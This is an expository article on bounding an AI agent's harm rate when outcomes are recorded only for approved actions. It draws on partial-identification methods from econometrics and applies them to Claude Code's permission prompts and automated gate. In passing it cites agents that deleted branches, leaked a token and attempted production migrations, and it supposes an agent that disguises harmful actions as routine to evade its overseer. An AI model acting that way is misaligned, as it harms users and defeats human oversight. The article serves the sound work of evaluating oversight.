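# Bounding an AI system's harm rate when outcomes are seen only for approved actions

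## Why an approval log does not reveal how safe a system is

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions on a computer as well as producing text. Some agents need a person's approval before they act. Claude Code, a programming agent from the company Anthropic, originally needed the user's approval by default for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Approval can prevent harmful actions like those listed in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations against a production database.

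An overseer approves or refuses each action an AI agent proposes before the action runs. The overseer can be a person or an automated gate, which is a second program that checks the agent's proposals. An approval log records the proposed actions, the decision on each, and the outcomes of the actions that ran. The log can't fully show how dangerous the agent is, because refused actions never run and so have no outcomes. Researchers call it the selective labels problem when an earlier decision determines which cases have outcomes. Most of what they know about it comes from econometrics and from work on bail and lending, and much less comes from work on AI agents.

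Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions. The overseer approves 97,000 and refuses 3,000, and 97 of the approved actions prove harmful. Suppose also that everyone agrees on what counts as harm and that harm from an approved action always comes to light. Even under these generous assumptions, the approval log does not reveal how safe the system is, because no one sees what the 3,000 refused actions would have done.

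The notation comes from *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022), which applies it to loans, bail and medical tests. D is 1 if the overseer approved the action and 0 if not. Y\* is 1 if the action would cause harm when run and 0 otherwise. Y\* is defined even for actions that are never run, so a command that would wipe a live database has Y\* = 1 even if the overseer refused it. X is whatever the log records about the action beforehand, such as the text of the command and the request that led to it. The log's outcome column records Y = D × Y\*, which equals Y\* for an approved action but is always 0 for a refused one, so a 0 for a refused action is no evidence that the action was harmless.

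Two harm rates matter from here on. Among approved actions the rate is p1 = 97/97,000, or 0.1%, and anyone with the log can compute it. Among refused actions, had they run, the rate is p0, and the log has nothing to compute it from. The would-be harm rate, the share of all proposed actions that would cause harm if every one ran, mixes the two in proportion to their numbers:

would-be harm rate = 0.97 × p1 + 0.03 × p0

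### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose first that all 3,000 refused actions were harmless, and then that all 3,000 were harmful. The miss rate in the table is the share of harmful proposed actions that the overseer approved.

| | Refused actions all harmless | Refused actions all harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions among the 100,000 proposed | 97 | 3,097 |
| Would-be harm rate | 0.097% | 3.097% |
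| Miss rate | 100% | about 3.1% |

The log would be the same whether the 3,000 refused actions were all harmless or all harmful. If they were all harmless, the agent is fairly safe and the overseer is useless, because it blocked 3,000 good actions and approved every bad one. If they were all harmful, the agent is about 32 times as dangerous and the overseer is excellent.

Reading the refused commands may be a good idea, since many will look dangerous or look fine. But judging them this way relies on the engineer's knowledge of what such commands tend to do, which comes from outside the log and needs its own justification.

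A longer log would narrow the estimate of p1 but not the range of possible values for p0. If the approved actions behave like independent draws, 97 harms in 97,000 actions put p1 between roughly 0.08% and 0.12% with 95% confidence. Ten times as much data with the same proportions would narrow that range to between 0.094% and 0.106%. The log would then include 30,000 refused actions, but no outcomes for any of them, so p0 could still be anything from 0 to 1.

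The economist Charles Manski gives the standard distinction between these two kinds of ignorance in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006). Statistical inference deals with sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample, while identification deals with what an analyst could conclude from a sample of unlimited size. The uncertainty about p1 is sampling error, so more logging shrinks it. The uncertainty about p0 is a failure of identification, and Molinari stresses in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) that such failures persist until somebody collects a different and better type of data.

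A quantity that is not identified can still be bounded. Its identified set is the collection of all values that fit the observed data and the stated assumptions, however large the sample. With no assumptions about the refused actions, and setting sampling error aside, the identified set for the would-be harm rate in the example runs from 0.097% to 3.097%. These bounds are sharp, meaning that they cannot be narrowed without more data or stronger assumptions, because the two worlds in the table both fit the log and attain the two ends. Values in between are also possible. For example, if 1,500 of the refused actions were harmful, the rate would be 1.597%. A report of "somewhere between 0% and 10%" would be correct but wider than necessary, and Molinari calls such a range an outer region. Reporting "at most 1%" would require an assumption, whether or not the analyst stated it.

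The approach goes back to *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988), which illustrates it with a study of homeless people in Minneapolis. Two researchers interviewed them in December 1985 and wanted to know how many had a home six months later. Of 106 men, they could find only 64 again, and 21 of those had a home. The share of men with a home was therefore between 21/106 (about 20%), if none of the 42 missing men had one, and 63/106 (about 59%), if all of them did. For the 31 women, of whom the researchers found 14, the range was 10% to 65%. The width of each range is the share of people with no recorded outcome.

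By that measure, the approval log looks better than it is, because only 3% of its outcomes are missing. A gap of three percentage points hardly matters when the rate being estimated is near one half, as it may have been in Minneapolis, but when the visible harm rate is 0.1%, the unseen harm can be about 30 times as large as the visible harm.

### Missing at random

The usual way to get a single number out of such data is to assume that the missing outcomes resemble the recorded ones. In its careful form the assumption is that refused and approved actions with the same recorded features are equally likely to be harmful. For every set of features x,

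P(Y\* = 1 | D = 0, X = x) = P(Y\* = 1 | D = 1, X = x).

Statisticians call this missing at random. In the crudest version, which ignores X, p0 equals p1. Three of the 3,000 refused actions would then have been harmful, giving a would-be harm rate of 0.1%.

Recorded features can change that answer considerably. Suppose the log marks which commands delete something, and 2,000 of the approved actions are deletions, 40 of them harmful (2%). The other 95,000 approved actions include 57 harmful ones (0.06%), and 2,500 of the 3,000 refused actions are deletions. Applying each type's harm rate to the refused actions gives 50 harmful deletions and 0.3 other harmful actions, so the would-be harm rate is about 0.147%. This calculation still assumes that refused actions are harmful at the same rate as approved ones, but now within each type.

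The assumption that outcomes are missing at random limits how well the overseer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. In the crude version, which ignores recorded features, the overseer approves 97 of 100 harmful actions, a miss rate of 97%, and approves harmless actions at the same rate, so it does no better than approving 97% of actions at random. When features are included, the limit applies only among actions with the same recorded features, where the overseer still cannot tell harmful from harmless. An assessor who believes that human review adds judgement beyond those features cannot also believe that outcomes are missing at random.

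We usually have good reason to think reviewers know more than the log records. A developer may know that the database named in a command is the live one, or that a colleague still needs the branch the agent wants to delete, and the log may not show either fact. Rambachan and colleagues make the same point about judges, whose release decisions probably depend on information that the data do not capture. If overseers use such knowledge well, refused actions are more harmful than approved actions that look the same in the log, and the calculation above is too optimistic. It could also be too pessimistic, if people refuse commands because they find them confusing or are annoyed.

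An automated gate can satisfy missing at random and still leave the harm rate of refused actions unknown. The gate that Anthropic built for Claude Code works only from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (its requests to run something); the designers strip out the agent's own commentary and the results of earlier calls. If a log stored exactly that input as X, the gate would have no private information, and missing at random would hold. But if the gate always gives the same answer to the same input, it never approves one action and refuses another with identical X. The log then contains no approved actions with the same X from which to estimate a refused action's harm rate. Researchers therefore pair missing at random with a second assumption, overlap, under which every combination of features has some chance of approval.

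No amount of logging can show whether outcomes are missing at random. Molinari describes this assumption as non-refutable, since only the outcomes of refused actions could contradict it, and those do not exist. According to Manski, researchers almost universally made a version of the assumption until the early 1970s. He also points out that an analyst who drops survey records with missing answers implicitly assumes that nonresponse is random. Dividing 97 by 97,000 and displaying the result on a dashboard as "the agent's harm rate" involves the same implicit assumption.

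### Bail and lending

The name "selective labels" comes from research on bail. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted to compare judges with predictive algorithms, but a defendant can fail to return to court only if a judge has released them. Released defendants are not a random sample, and unrecorded factors can influence both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues had the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a larger study of whether machine learning could improve on judges' decisions, because their data recorded crimes only by released defendants.

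In an approval log, the overseer corresponds to the judge, approval to release, and harm to misconduct. The bail researchers mostly wanted to know how a replacement for the judge would perform. With an AI agent, the source of the cases also matters, because the agent's developer is responsible for its proposals in a way that nobody is responsible for a pool of defendants.

Lenders face the same problem. A bank sees repayment only on loans it granted, so it trains its scoring model on those borrowers and then applies the model to all applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains that this makes the model less accurate. Attempts to fill in the missing outcomes are called "reject inference". One common method, augmentation, reweights the accepted applicants to represent all applicants. According to *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit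 Scoring* (2019), it assumes that the chance of default does not depend on whether the bank accepted the application, which is again the missing-at-random assumption. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that where this assumption fails, the inference rests entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, treats this problem as central to judging AI systems in settings where people currently decide, since the evaluation data come from the process the new system is supposed to improve. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, point out that the European Union's AI Act requires appropriate levels of accuracy from high-risk systems, but a figure computed only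 from observed outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most. Their examples are bail, credit and health care, but the argument does not depend on them.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

The approval rate in the running example comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reported it in August 2026 as the share of permission prompts that Claude Code's users approve. The company's earlier account of how it built the automated gate put the share at 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

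Anthropic reads the 97% in two ways at once. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but so high a rate suggests that many users click through by reflex. Both readings are plausible, and the rate alone cannot apportion the credit and the blame. Write h for the would-be harm rate, m for the miss rate and a for the share of harmless actions that the reviewer approves. Then

0.97 = m × h + a × (1 − h).

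That is one equation with three unknowns. In the running example, the 97 observed harms give a second equation, m × h = 0.00097, but two equations are not enough to determine three unknowns. Both equations hold if h is 3.097% and a careful reviewer approves everything harmless and stops nearly everything harmful. They also hold if h is 0.1% and the reviewer approves 97% of prompts without reading them.

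The rejected plans are evidence that Claude Code users do not simply approve whatever appears on the screen. But users can reject a safe plan because it is clumsy or solves the wrong problem, so the gap between the 39% rejection rate for plans and the 3% rate for commands does not measure how inattentive users are to commands. The rise in the command approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. The agent may have improved, users may have grown more tired of being asked, or the mix of commands that still trigger a prompt may have changed.

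That last possibility is serious because prompts cover only part of what the agent does. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. Actions that ran this way had no meaningful overseer. An assessor who computes p1 from answered prompts learns nothing about these actions, and must decide which actions count as "proposed" before any percentage is very meaningful.

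Evidence about how much attention users pay must come from something other than the approval rate. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands provides some, because the experimenters knew beforehand that those commands were dangerous. The company concluded that an automated gate was at least as safe as the typical user's approval decisions, and on August 14, 2026 it made the gate the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

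Replacing a human overseer with the gate leaves the same gap in the log, because a command that either one blocks never runs and so has no outcome to record. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial by the gate. Anthropic offers this as evidence that the gate is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". That may well be true, but the figure doesn't show it, because it would be the same if every blocked command had been harmless.

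## Stating the claim and computing bounds without assumptions

Someone who asks how safe a system is may mean the agent, the overseer, or the two together. Each question has a different numerical answer, and an approval log is enough to determine only one of them.

### Three claims and who needs them

The harm rate under oversight is the share of all proposed actions that the overseer approved and that caused harm. In the running example it is 97 in 100,000, or 0.097%. A company that plans to keep the same agent and the same overseer needs this number. It is slightly lower than p1, the 0.1% harm rate among approved actions, because it divides the same 97 harms by all 100,000 proposals. The relative difference grows as the overseer refuses more actions. If the overseer refused half of them, p1 would be double the harm rate under oversight. A low harm rate under oversight does not prove that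 the agent is safe, because an overseer who refused everything would bring the rate to zero whatever the agent proposed.

The would-be harm rate is the harm rate if every proposed action ran. Anyone who wants to drop or loosen the approval step needs this rate, and a developer needs it to check whether a new model proposes fewer harmful actions than the old one. The rate covers only the actions in the log. An agent that was never refused might go on to propose different actions, so the rate is not quite a forecast of harm without an overseer.

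The miss rate matters to whoever chooses or trains the overseer. Anthropic reports a miss rate of 17% for the gate in Claude Code, measured on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. It considers this a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission prompts, but arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It could not have computed the miss rate from the gate's own approvals and refusals.

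All three rates depend on which actions count as proposed. File reads and edits inside the project folder never reach Claude Code's gate, because fixed rules allow both. Suppose the agent in the running example also took 400,000 such actions, all harmless, and the assessor counts them as approved. The harm rate under oversight falls from 0.097% of the commands that reached review to 0.019% of all the agent's actions, and the highest possible would-be harm rate falls from 3.097% to about 0.62%, although the agent and the overseer haven't changed. The miss rate doesn't change, because it counts only harmful actions.

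### The bounds

Write P(D=1) for the approved share of actions and P(D=0) for the refused share. The three rates are then:

harm rate under oversight = P(D=1) × p1

would-be harm rate = P(D=1) × p1 + P(D=0) × p0

miss rate = P(D=1) × p1 / (P(D=1) × p1 + P(D=0) × p0)

Only p0 is missing from the log. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the worst-case bounds.

| | Lower end | Upper end | Running example |
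|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate under oversight | P(D=1) × p1 | the same | 0.097% |
| Would-be harm rate | P(D=1) × p1 | P(D=1) × p1 + P(D=0) | 0.097% to 3.097% |
| Miss rate | P(D=1) × p1 / (P(D=1) × p1 + P(D=0)) | 1 | 3.1% to 100% |

The bound on the would-be harm rate comes from Manski, who derived it for any outcome with a known minimum and maximum. For a yes-or-no outcome, the width of the interval equals the refusal rate, here three percentage points, whatever the value of p1. An assessor can therefore work out how informative the interval will be before looking at any outcomes.

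Manski suggests that economists overlooked such a simple result partly because they were fixated on single-number answers, and partly because they assumed that bounds were hard to estimate and rarely informative. The second concern has some force for rare harms, but the upper bound still excludes some harm rates. For this log, it excludes the possibility that 5% of the agent's proposals were harmful.

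This interval is also worth computing before any narrower one. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, argues that inference from the data alone gives people with different beliefs a set of conclusions they can all accept, and that each added assumption makes the result less credible. In the running example, a vendor who reports a would-be harm rate of 0.1% and a critic who reports 3% can both be consistent with the log, because they disagree about the 3,000 refused actions. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, complains that much social research degenerates into this kind of advocacy, in which researchers with the same data argue over its interpretation.

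Bounding the miss rate takes a little more algebra, because p0 is in the denominator. Rambachan and colleagues derive similar bounds for predictive algorithms, for example on the share of defaulting borrowers whom a credit score would flag. Their case is harder because the unseen outcomes affect both the numerator and the denominator, whereas the numerator of the miss rate involves only approved actions, whose outcomes are in the log.

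If no approved action caused harm, the miss rate is zero when at least one refused action was harmful and undefined when none was. The log is consistent with both cases because it records outcomes only for approved actions.

The two uncertain rates respond very differently to the number of harmful actions among the 3,000 refused:

| Harmful refused actions | Would-be harm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
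| 0 | 0.097% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.100% | 97% |
| 97 | 0.194% | 50% |
| 300 | 0.397% | 24.4% |
| 1,500 | 1.597% | 6.1% |
| 3,000 | 3.097% | 3.1% |

As the number of refused actions assumed to be harmful rises, the miss rate drops steeply at first, while the would-be harm rate climbs steadily. If only 97 of the refused actions were harmful, about one in 31, the overseer caught half of all harmful proposals.

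The would-be harm rate multiplied by the miss rate always equals the harm rate under oversight, 0.097%, so the lower one is, the higher the other must be. For example, if the would-be harm rate is at most 0.5%, the miss rate is at least 19.4%. A vendor might want to advertise a would-be harm rate of at most 1% and a miss rate of at most 10%. Both claims can be true, but only if between 873 and 903 of the 3,000 refused actions were harmful, which is a narrow range to assume for actions that never ran.

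Bounds on the difference between two agents are wider than the bounds on either agent alone. Suppose a new version of the agent also proposes 100,000 actions, the overseer refuses 2,000 of them, and 49 approved actions prove harmful. We know from the log that the harm rate under oversight has roughly halved, but the new would-be harm rate lies anywhere between 0.049% and 2.049%. Manski bounds such a difference by subtracting opposite ends of the two intervals, which gives a change between a fall of 3.048 percentage points and a rise of 1.952. The new version may therefore propose far fewer or far more harmful actions than the old one. The range is five points wide, which is the sum of the two refusal rates.

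### Proof that the bounds are sharp

No value outside the bounds is possible, because the harmful share of refused actions cannot be less than 0 or more than 1. To show that every value inside them is possible, we can construct a world for any number q between 0 and 1. This world has the same proposed actions, recorded features, overseer decisions and outcomes of approved actions as the log, and a share q of the refused actions with each set of features would be harmful. The log shows a 0 for every refused action whether or not it would have been harmful, so the log is the same for every q. The would-be harm rate in this world is P(D=1) × p1 + P(D=0) × q, which takes every value in the interval, including both ends, as q goes from 0 to 1.

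The same worlds prove the result for the miss rate, except that q = 0 now gives the maximum and q = 1 the minimum. When q is 0, every harmful action got through, so the miss rate is 100%.

The proof also shows that no other analysis of the same log can do better. A method that uses only the log must give the same answer in all of these worlds. If its estimate of the would-be harm rate is 0.1%, the estimate is still 0.1% in the world where the true rate is 3.097%.

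Both extreme cases are hard to believe, because they require an overseer who refused only harmful actions or only harmless ones. But excluding them requires an assumption about the overseer, such as a limit on how much refused actions can differ from similar approved ones. Rambachan and colleagues treat the worst-case bounds as the special case in which that limit is too loose to exclude anything.

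### What recorded features add

It seems natural that a richer log should narrow the interval. Take the earlier split of the example into commands that delete something and commands that do not:

| | Approved | Harmful among approved | Refused | Would-be harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 2,000 | 40 | 2,500 | 0.9% to 56.4% |
| Other actions | 95,000 | 57 | 500 | 0.06% to 0.58% |
| All actions | 97,000 | 97 | 3,000 | 0.097% to 3.097% |

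The bottom row has not moved. Within each type the width of the interval is that type's refusal rate, and when the analyst weights the types by their share of all actions, the widths add up to the overall refusal rate:

Σ P(X=x) × P(D=0 | X=x) = P(D=0).

This holds no matter how many features the log records. Manski makes the general point that observing another variable helps identify the overall distribution only when combined with an assumption about how that variable relates to the outcomes. Liu and colleagues, for example, obtain single numbers for an algorithm's performance by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of case has some chance of selection. Where the decision-maker may have seen more than the data show, they obtain only partial identification, and for a particular choice of loss function.

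Features do show where the uncertainty lies. Deletions are 4.5% of the proposed actions in the table but 83% of the refused ones, so they account for most of the three-point gap. Manski describes the degree of ignorance at each value of a feature as proportional to the share of outcomes missing there. In his Minneapolis data, the chance of having a home six months later was between 24% and 55% for men whose best job had paid $50 a week. The range was wider for men whose best job had paid $600, from 23% to 66%, because the interviewers lost touch with more of them.

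Without assuming anything about refusals, an assessor can use the table to make the fairly strong claim that at most 0.58% of actions other than deletions would cause harm. The table also shows that money for investigating refused actions should go mostly to deletions.

Adding finer features to X does not narrow the overall bounds. Suppose X includes everything the gate reads, and the gate always makes the same decision on the same input. The harm rate is then known for each input the gate approves and can be anywhere from 0 to 100% for each input it doesn't. The bounds on the average harm rate over all inputs are still 0.097% and 3.097%.

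### Harm that nobody notices

The calculations so far assume that harm from an approved action is always discovered, which is optimistic. An access token copied to the wrong server may sit there for months before anyone misuses it. A developer who notices that a branch was deleted may restore it and tell nobody. In such cases the log shows a 0 for an approved action that was harmful.

Let s be the share of harms from approved actions that someone detects and records. If every recorded harm is real, the true number among approved actions is 97/s. Suppose the assessor is willing to assume that at least half of such harms come to light. The true number then lies between 97 and 194, and the results change as follows:

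- The harm rate under oversight, previously a single number, now lies between 0.097% and 0.194%.
- The would-be harm rate lies between 0.097% and 3.194%, since at most 194 approved and 3,000 refused actions were harmful.
- The miss rate still lies between 3.1% and 100%. Its lower end combines the smallest possible number of misses, 97, with the largest possible number of catches.

Unnoticed harm has little effect on the would-be harm rate here, because the refused actions already contribute three percentage points of uncertainty. It has a large effect on the harm rate under oversight, which could be as high as 0.97% if the assessor were sure only that at least a tenth of harms come to light. With no minimum detection rate, every approved action might have done unnoticed damage, and the upper bounds would rise to 97% for the harm rate under oversight and 100% for the would-be harm rate. The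 "worst-case" figure of 3.097% therefore depends on an assumption about detection, which any report giving the figure should state. The assessor cannot get the minimum detection rate from the log and has to establish it through a separate search for unreported damage.

Detection may also differ between overseers, which complicates comparisons. Anthropic had a model grade the severity of any harm in coding sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated gate. Neither percentage is a harm rate under oversight, because both leave out unflagged sessions and any harm in them.

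The gap could also arise without any difference in harm. Suppose manual and automated oversight each had 10 seriously harmful sessions out of the same total, and the pipeline caught all 20. If it flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automated ones, the seriously harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Nothing suggests that this happened, and Anthropic has other evidence for its gate. But comparing the two overseers' harm rates requires knowing, for each, the total number of sessions, how many the pipeline flagged, and how much harm it missed.

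### Two equations and three unknowns

Chatbot operators also face missing outcomes, since few users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down and unhappy users click more readily. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) try to estimate the share of satisfactory answers from these clicks. Nobody blocks answers here, but the algebra closely resembles that of an approval log.

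Let q be the share of answers that satisfy the user, r₊ the chance that a satisfied user gives feedback, and r₋ the chance that a dissatisfied user does. If the feedback is honest, then

share of answers with a thumbs-up = q × r₊

share of answers with a thumbs-down = (1 − q) × r₋

The operator can read both left-hand sides off a dashboard, but the two equations have three unknowns. In one of the paper's examples, 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. Manski's bound then puts q between 5%, if all the users who gave no rating were dissatisfied, and 90%, if they were all satisfied.

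Morandi and Viswanathan get an estimate by adding knowledge about how people respond. They assume that r₊ is probably around 7% and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, with a generous margin around both figures. These assumptions are priors, probability distributions that the analyst chooses before seeing the data. They leave the prior on q vague.

They tested the method on a public dataset of chatbot answers, 62.5% of which were satisfactory, meaning that the language model GPT-4 scored them at least 7 out of 10. They hid the scores and simulated biased feedback on about 10,000 answers grouped into 18 topics. The plain average of the simulated feedback put the satisfactory share at 26%. A model that allowed for differences between topics, but assumed that satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often, estimated 36%. The model with the two priors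 estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Over 50 repetitions of the simulation, its interval always contained the true value, while the equal-response model's much narrower interval never did.

These results are less encouraging than they look, because the priors suited the simulation. The simulator drew the baseline response rate uniformly from between 2% and 12%, which averages 7%, and the prior was also centred on 7%. When the researchers removed the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users, the model with the priors missed the truth by 12.5 points, while the plain average missed it by 2.5. The experiment shows that roughly correct assumptions about response rates give a roughly correct answer, but not that an operator will have such assumptions. The researchers advise operators to vary the priors and see whether the estimate moves.

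The equal-response model predicted the observed feedback almost as well as the model with the priors, even though its estimate of q was 26 points off. Likewise, in approval logs, a good fit to the recorded data doesn't show that a model is right about the unrecorded data.

An assessor could treat an approval log in the same way, by assuming a value for the share of harmless actions that the overseer approves. The two equations from the running example then give a single answer. If the overseer approves 99% of harmless actions, the would-be harm rate is 2.12% and the miss rate is 4.6%. If the overseer approves 98%, the rates are 1.12% and 8.7%. Changing the assumption by one percentage point changes both results by a factor of nearly two, and few people could say from experience whether a reviewer wrongly refuses one harmless command in a hundred or one in fifty.

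### Why approval is not a harm label

The overseer's decisions are not a reliable substitute for the missing outcomes. In the running example, counting refused actions as harmful and approved ones as harmless would give a would-be harm rate of exactly 3% and a miss rate of zero, but 97 approved actions were harmful. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command 86.4% of the time, so approval can be very weak evidence of harmlessness. Refusal is also imperfect evidence of harm, since people can refuse safe actions.

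Even attentive reviewers would label the same actions differently. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three reviewers sort 125 actions by a coding agent into three groups: safe, needing a person's approval, and to be blocked. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. If each had served as the overseer and refused every action they hadn't called safe, the shortcut would have put the would-be harm rate at 30% for the pragmatic reviewer and 64% for the cautious one.

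Turan used language models playing three characters as reviewers and chose difficult actions, so 0.52 is a poor guide to how often people would disagree about ordinary commands. Studies with human reviewers find more agreement, though not always much more. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people labelled the safety of each of 84 agent actions, and all three agreed on 70. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people judged whether an agent had stayed within its limits over a whole task, and they agreed on 128 of 160 tasks. The two reviewers in *LPS-Bench* (2026) agreed on 210 of 216 tasks. Both had backgrounds in agent safety and worked from a written criterion for each case, which probably explains much of their agreement.

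Y\* is narrower than risk because it concerns what would happen if the action ran. Turan concludes that there is no single correct label for whether an action is risky, which may be right, since risk depends partly on how much danger a person will tolerate. Reviewers can therefore disagree about the risk of a command that would have deleted nothing of value. Agreement between reviewers does not settle Y\* either. Under the criteria in *LPS-Bench*, an agent is unsafe if it relies on an unverified assumption, which it can do without causing any harm.

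Before computing anything, an assessor has to write down what counts as harm, including how severe the damage must be and whether damage the user asked for is included. If reasonable people would define harm differently, the assessor can repeat the calculation for each definition. If a stricter definition counted only 60 of the 97 harmful approved actions in the running example, the harm rate under oversight would fall by more than a third, to 0.06%. The would-be harm rate would lie between 0.06% and 3.06%. Its upper end would barely change because nearly all of it comes from the refused actions.

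## Narrowing the bounds with assumptions about refused actions

In the running example, the worst-case interval for the would-be harm rate is 0.097% to 3.097%. Rambachan and colleagues narrow this interval by assuming a limit on how much refused actions differ from approved actions with the same recorded features.

For each set of features x, let p1(x) and p0(x) be the harm rates of approved and refused actions. Their difference is

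δ(x) = p0(x) − p1(x).

The would-be harm rate for actions with those features is then

p1(x) + P(D=0 | X=x) × δ(x),

and averaging over all proposed actions gives the overall rate. Everything here except δ(x) comes from the log. The analyst chooses the lowest and highest values of δ(x) that seem believable, and the formula turns them into the two ends of an interval. The interval is sharp, because the log cannot rule out any δ(x) between the chosen limits.

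If both limits are zero, refused actions are exactly as risky as similar approved ones. This is the missing-at-random assumption, and it shrinks the interval to a single number. If the limits are −p1(x) and 1 − p1(x), p0(x) can be anything from 0 to 1, and the bounds are the worst-case ones again. Many researchers still assume missing at random and use the single number. Ulichney and Coston (2026) do so in *Beyond the Training Distribution* to estimate how a prediction model will perform in a new population.

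### Refused actions are at least as risky as approved ones

The mildest useful assumption is p0(x) ≥ p1(x), or δ(x) ≥ 0. It holds if the overseer is no worse than chance at telling harmful actions from harmless ones that look the same in the log. In the running example, ignoring features, this assumption implies that at least 3 of the 3,000 refused actions would have been harmful. That raises the lower bound on the would-be harm rate from 0.097% to 0.100%, leaves its upper bound at 3.097%, and reduces the highest possible miss rate from 100% to 97%.

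The assumption narrows the bounds further if it holds separately for deletions and for other actions. Approved deletions were harmful 2% of the time, so at least 50 of the 2,500 refused deletions would have been harmful. The lower bound becomes 0.147%, and the miss rate is at most 66%.

An overseer can be worse than chance, though. A user who refuses whatever looks unfamiliar may block mostly harmless commands and approve harmful ones that look routine. An agent that disguised its harmful actions as routine work would have the same effect. A gate might also do worse than chance if it refuses every command containing the word "production", including harmless queries, but approves a script that reaches the production database under another name.

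### Refused actions are at most Γ times as risky

An upper limit needs a second assumption, and a common one is a cap on the ratio:

p0(x) ≤ Γ × p1(x).

Kleinberg and colleagues did something similar for bail when they evaluated their algorithm under different assumptions about how much more often detained defendants would have failed to appear. Lenders do this too when they scale up the default rate of accepted applicants and apply it to rejected ones.

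With Γ = 20 and no features, at most 60 of the refused actions (2%) would have been harmful. The would-be harm rate is then between 0.100% and 0.157%, and the miss rate is between 62% and 97%. These bounds are much narrower than the worst-case bounds, but the improvement comes entirely from assuming that Γ is 20.

We can see what that number means by working out the miss rate for a given ratio r = p0/p1. Since p1 cancels out,

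miss rate = 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.03 × r).

| Refused actions' harm rate as a multiple of approved actions' | Harmful refused actions | Would-be harm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.100% | 97% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.106% | 92% |
| 20 | 60 | 0.157% | 62% |
| 134 | 402 | 0.499% | 19% |
| 158 | 474 | 0.571% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.097% | 3.1% |

Capping the ratio therefore assumes that the overseer is not very good at catching harmful proposals. A vendor who caps Γ at 20 assumes that the overseer misses at least 62% of them, so the vendor cannot also claim that its review is careful. In this log, the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for its gate would mean that refused actions were 158 times as risky as approved ones.

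The formula also shows why values of Γ from other fields do not carry over. In lending, Γ is commonly set to 2 or 3. If a bank funds a third of its applications and the rest are three times as likely to default, it has turned away about 86% of the would-be defaulters. If an overseer refuses 3% of actions and those are three times as risky as the rest, it has stopped less than 9% of the harm. A small Γ might suit a reviewer who clears each prompt in a second and knows nothing beyond what is in the log, but not a developer who knows something the log omits, such as which database is live.

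### Why adding features can widen the interval

If Γ = 20 within each type of action, up to 40% of the refused deletions (1,000) and 1.2% of the other refused actions (6) could have been harmful. The upper end of the would-be harm rate then rises to 1.103%, seven times the figure without features.

| Assumption | Would-be harm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.097% to 3.097% | 3.1% to 100% |
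| Refused at least as risky | 0.100% to 3.097% | 3.1% to 97% |
| Refused 1 to 20 times as risky | 0.100% to 0.157% | 62% to 97% |
| At least as risky, within each type | 0.147% to 3.097% | 3.1% to 66% |
| 1 to 20 times as risky, within each type | 0.147% to 1.103% | 8.8% to 66% |

Using more information widens the interval here because the two caps are different assumptions. Without features, the factor of 20 has to cover every difference between refused and approved actions. Most refused actions are deletions, which alone makes the refused actions about 17 times as risky and leaves a factor of only 1.2 for anything the overseer knew that the log did not record. When the cap applies within each action type, the whole factor of 20 is available for such knowledge. A value of Γ therefore means little unless the assessor also lists the features in X, and a richer X usually justifies a smaller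 Γ.

### Limiting the odds instead

A ratio limit can produce impossible rates. With Γ = 60, the cap for refused deletions would be 120%, and the analyst would have to cut it back to 100%. Limiting the odds avoids this:

p0(x) / (1 − p0(x)) ≤ Γ × p1(x) / (1 − p1(x)).

When harm is rare, limiting the odds ratio gives almost the same result as limiting the probability ratio. Without features, Γ = 20 gives an upper end of 0.156% with the odds ratio and 0.157% with the probability ratio. The difference is larger for deletions, where the cap on p0(x) is 29% with the odds ratio and 40% with the probability ratio.

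The odds limit can also be read as a statement about the overseer. By Bayes' rule, for actions with the same features,

(odds of harm if refused) / (odds of harm if approved) = (odds of approval if harmless) / (odds of approval if harmful).
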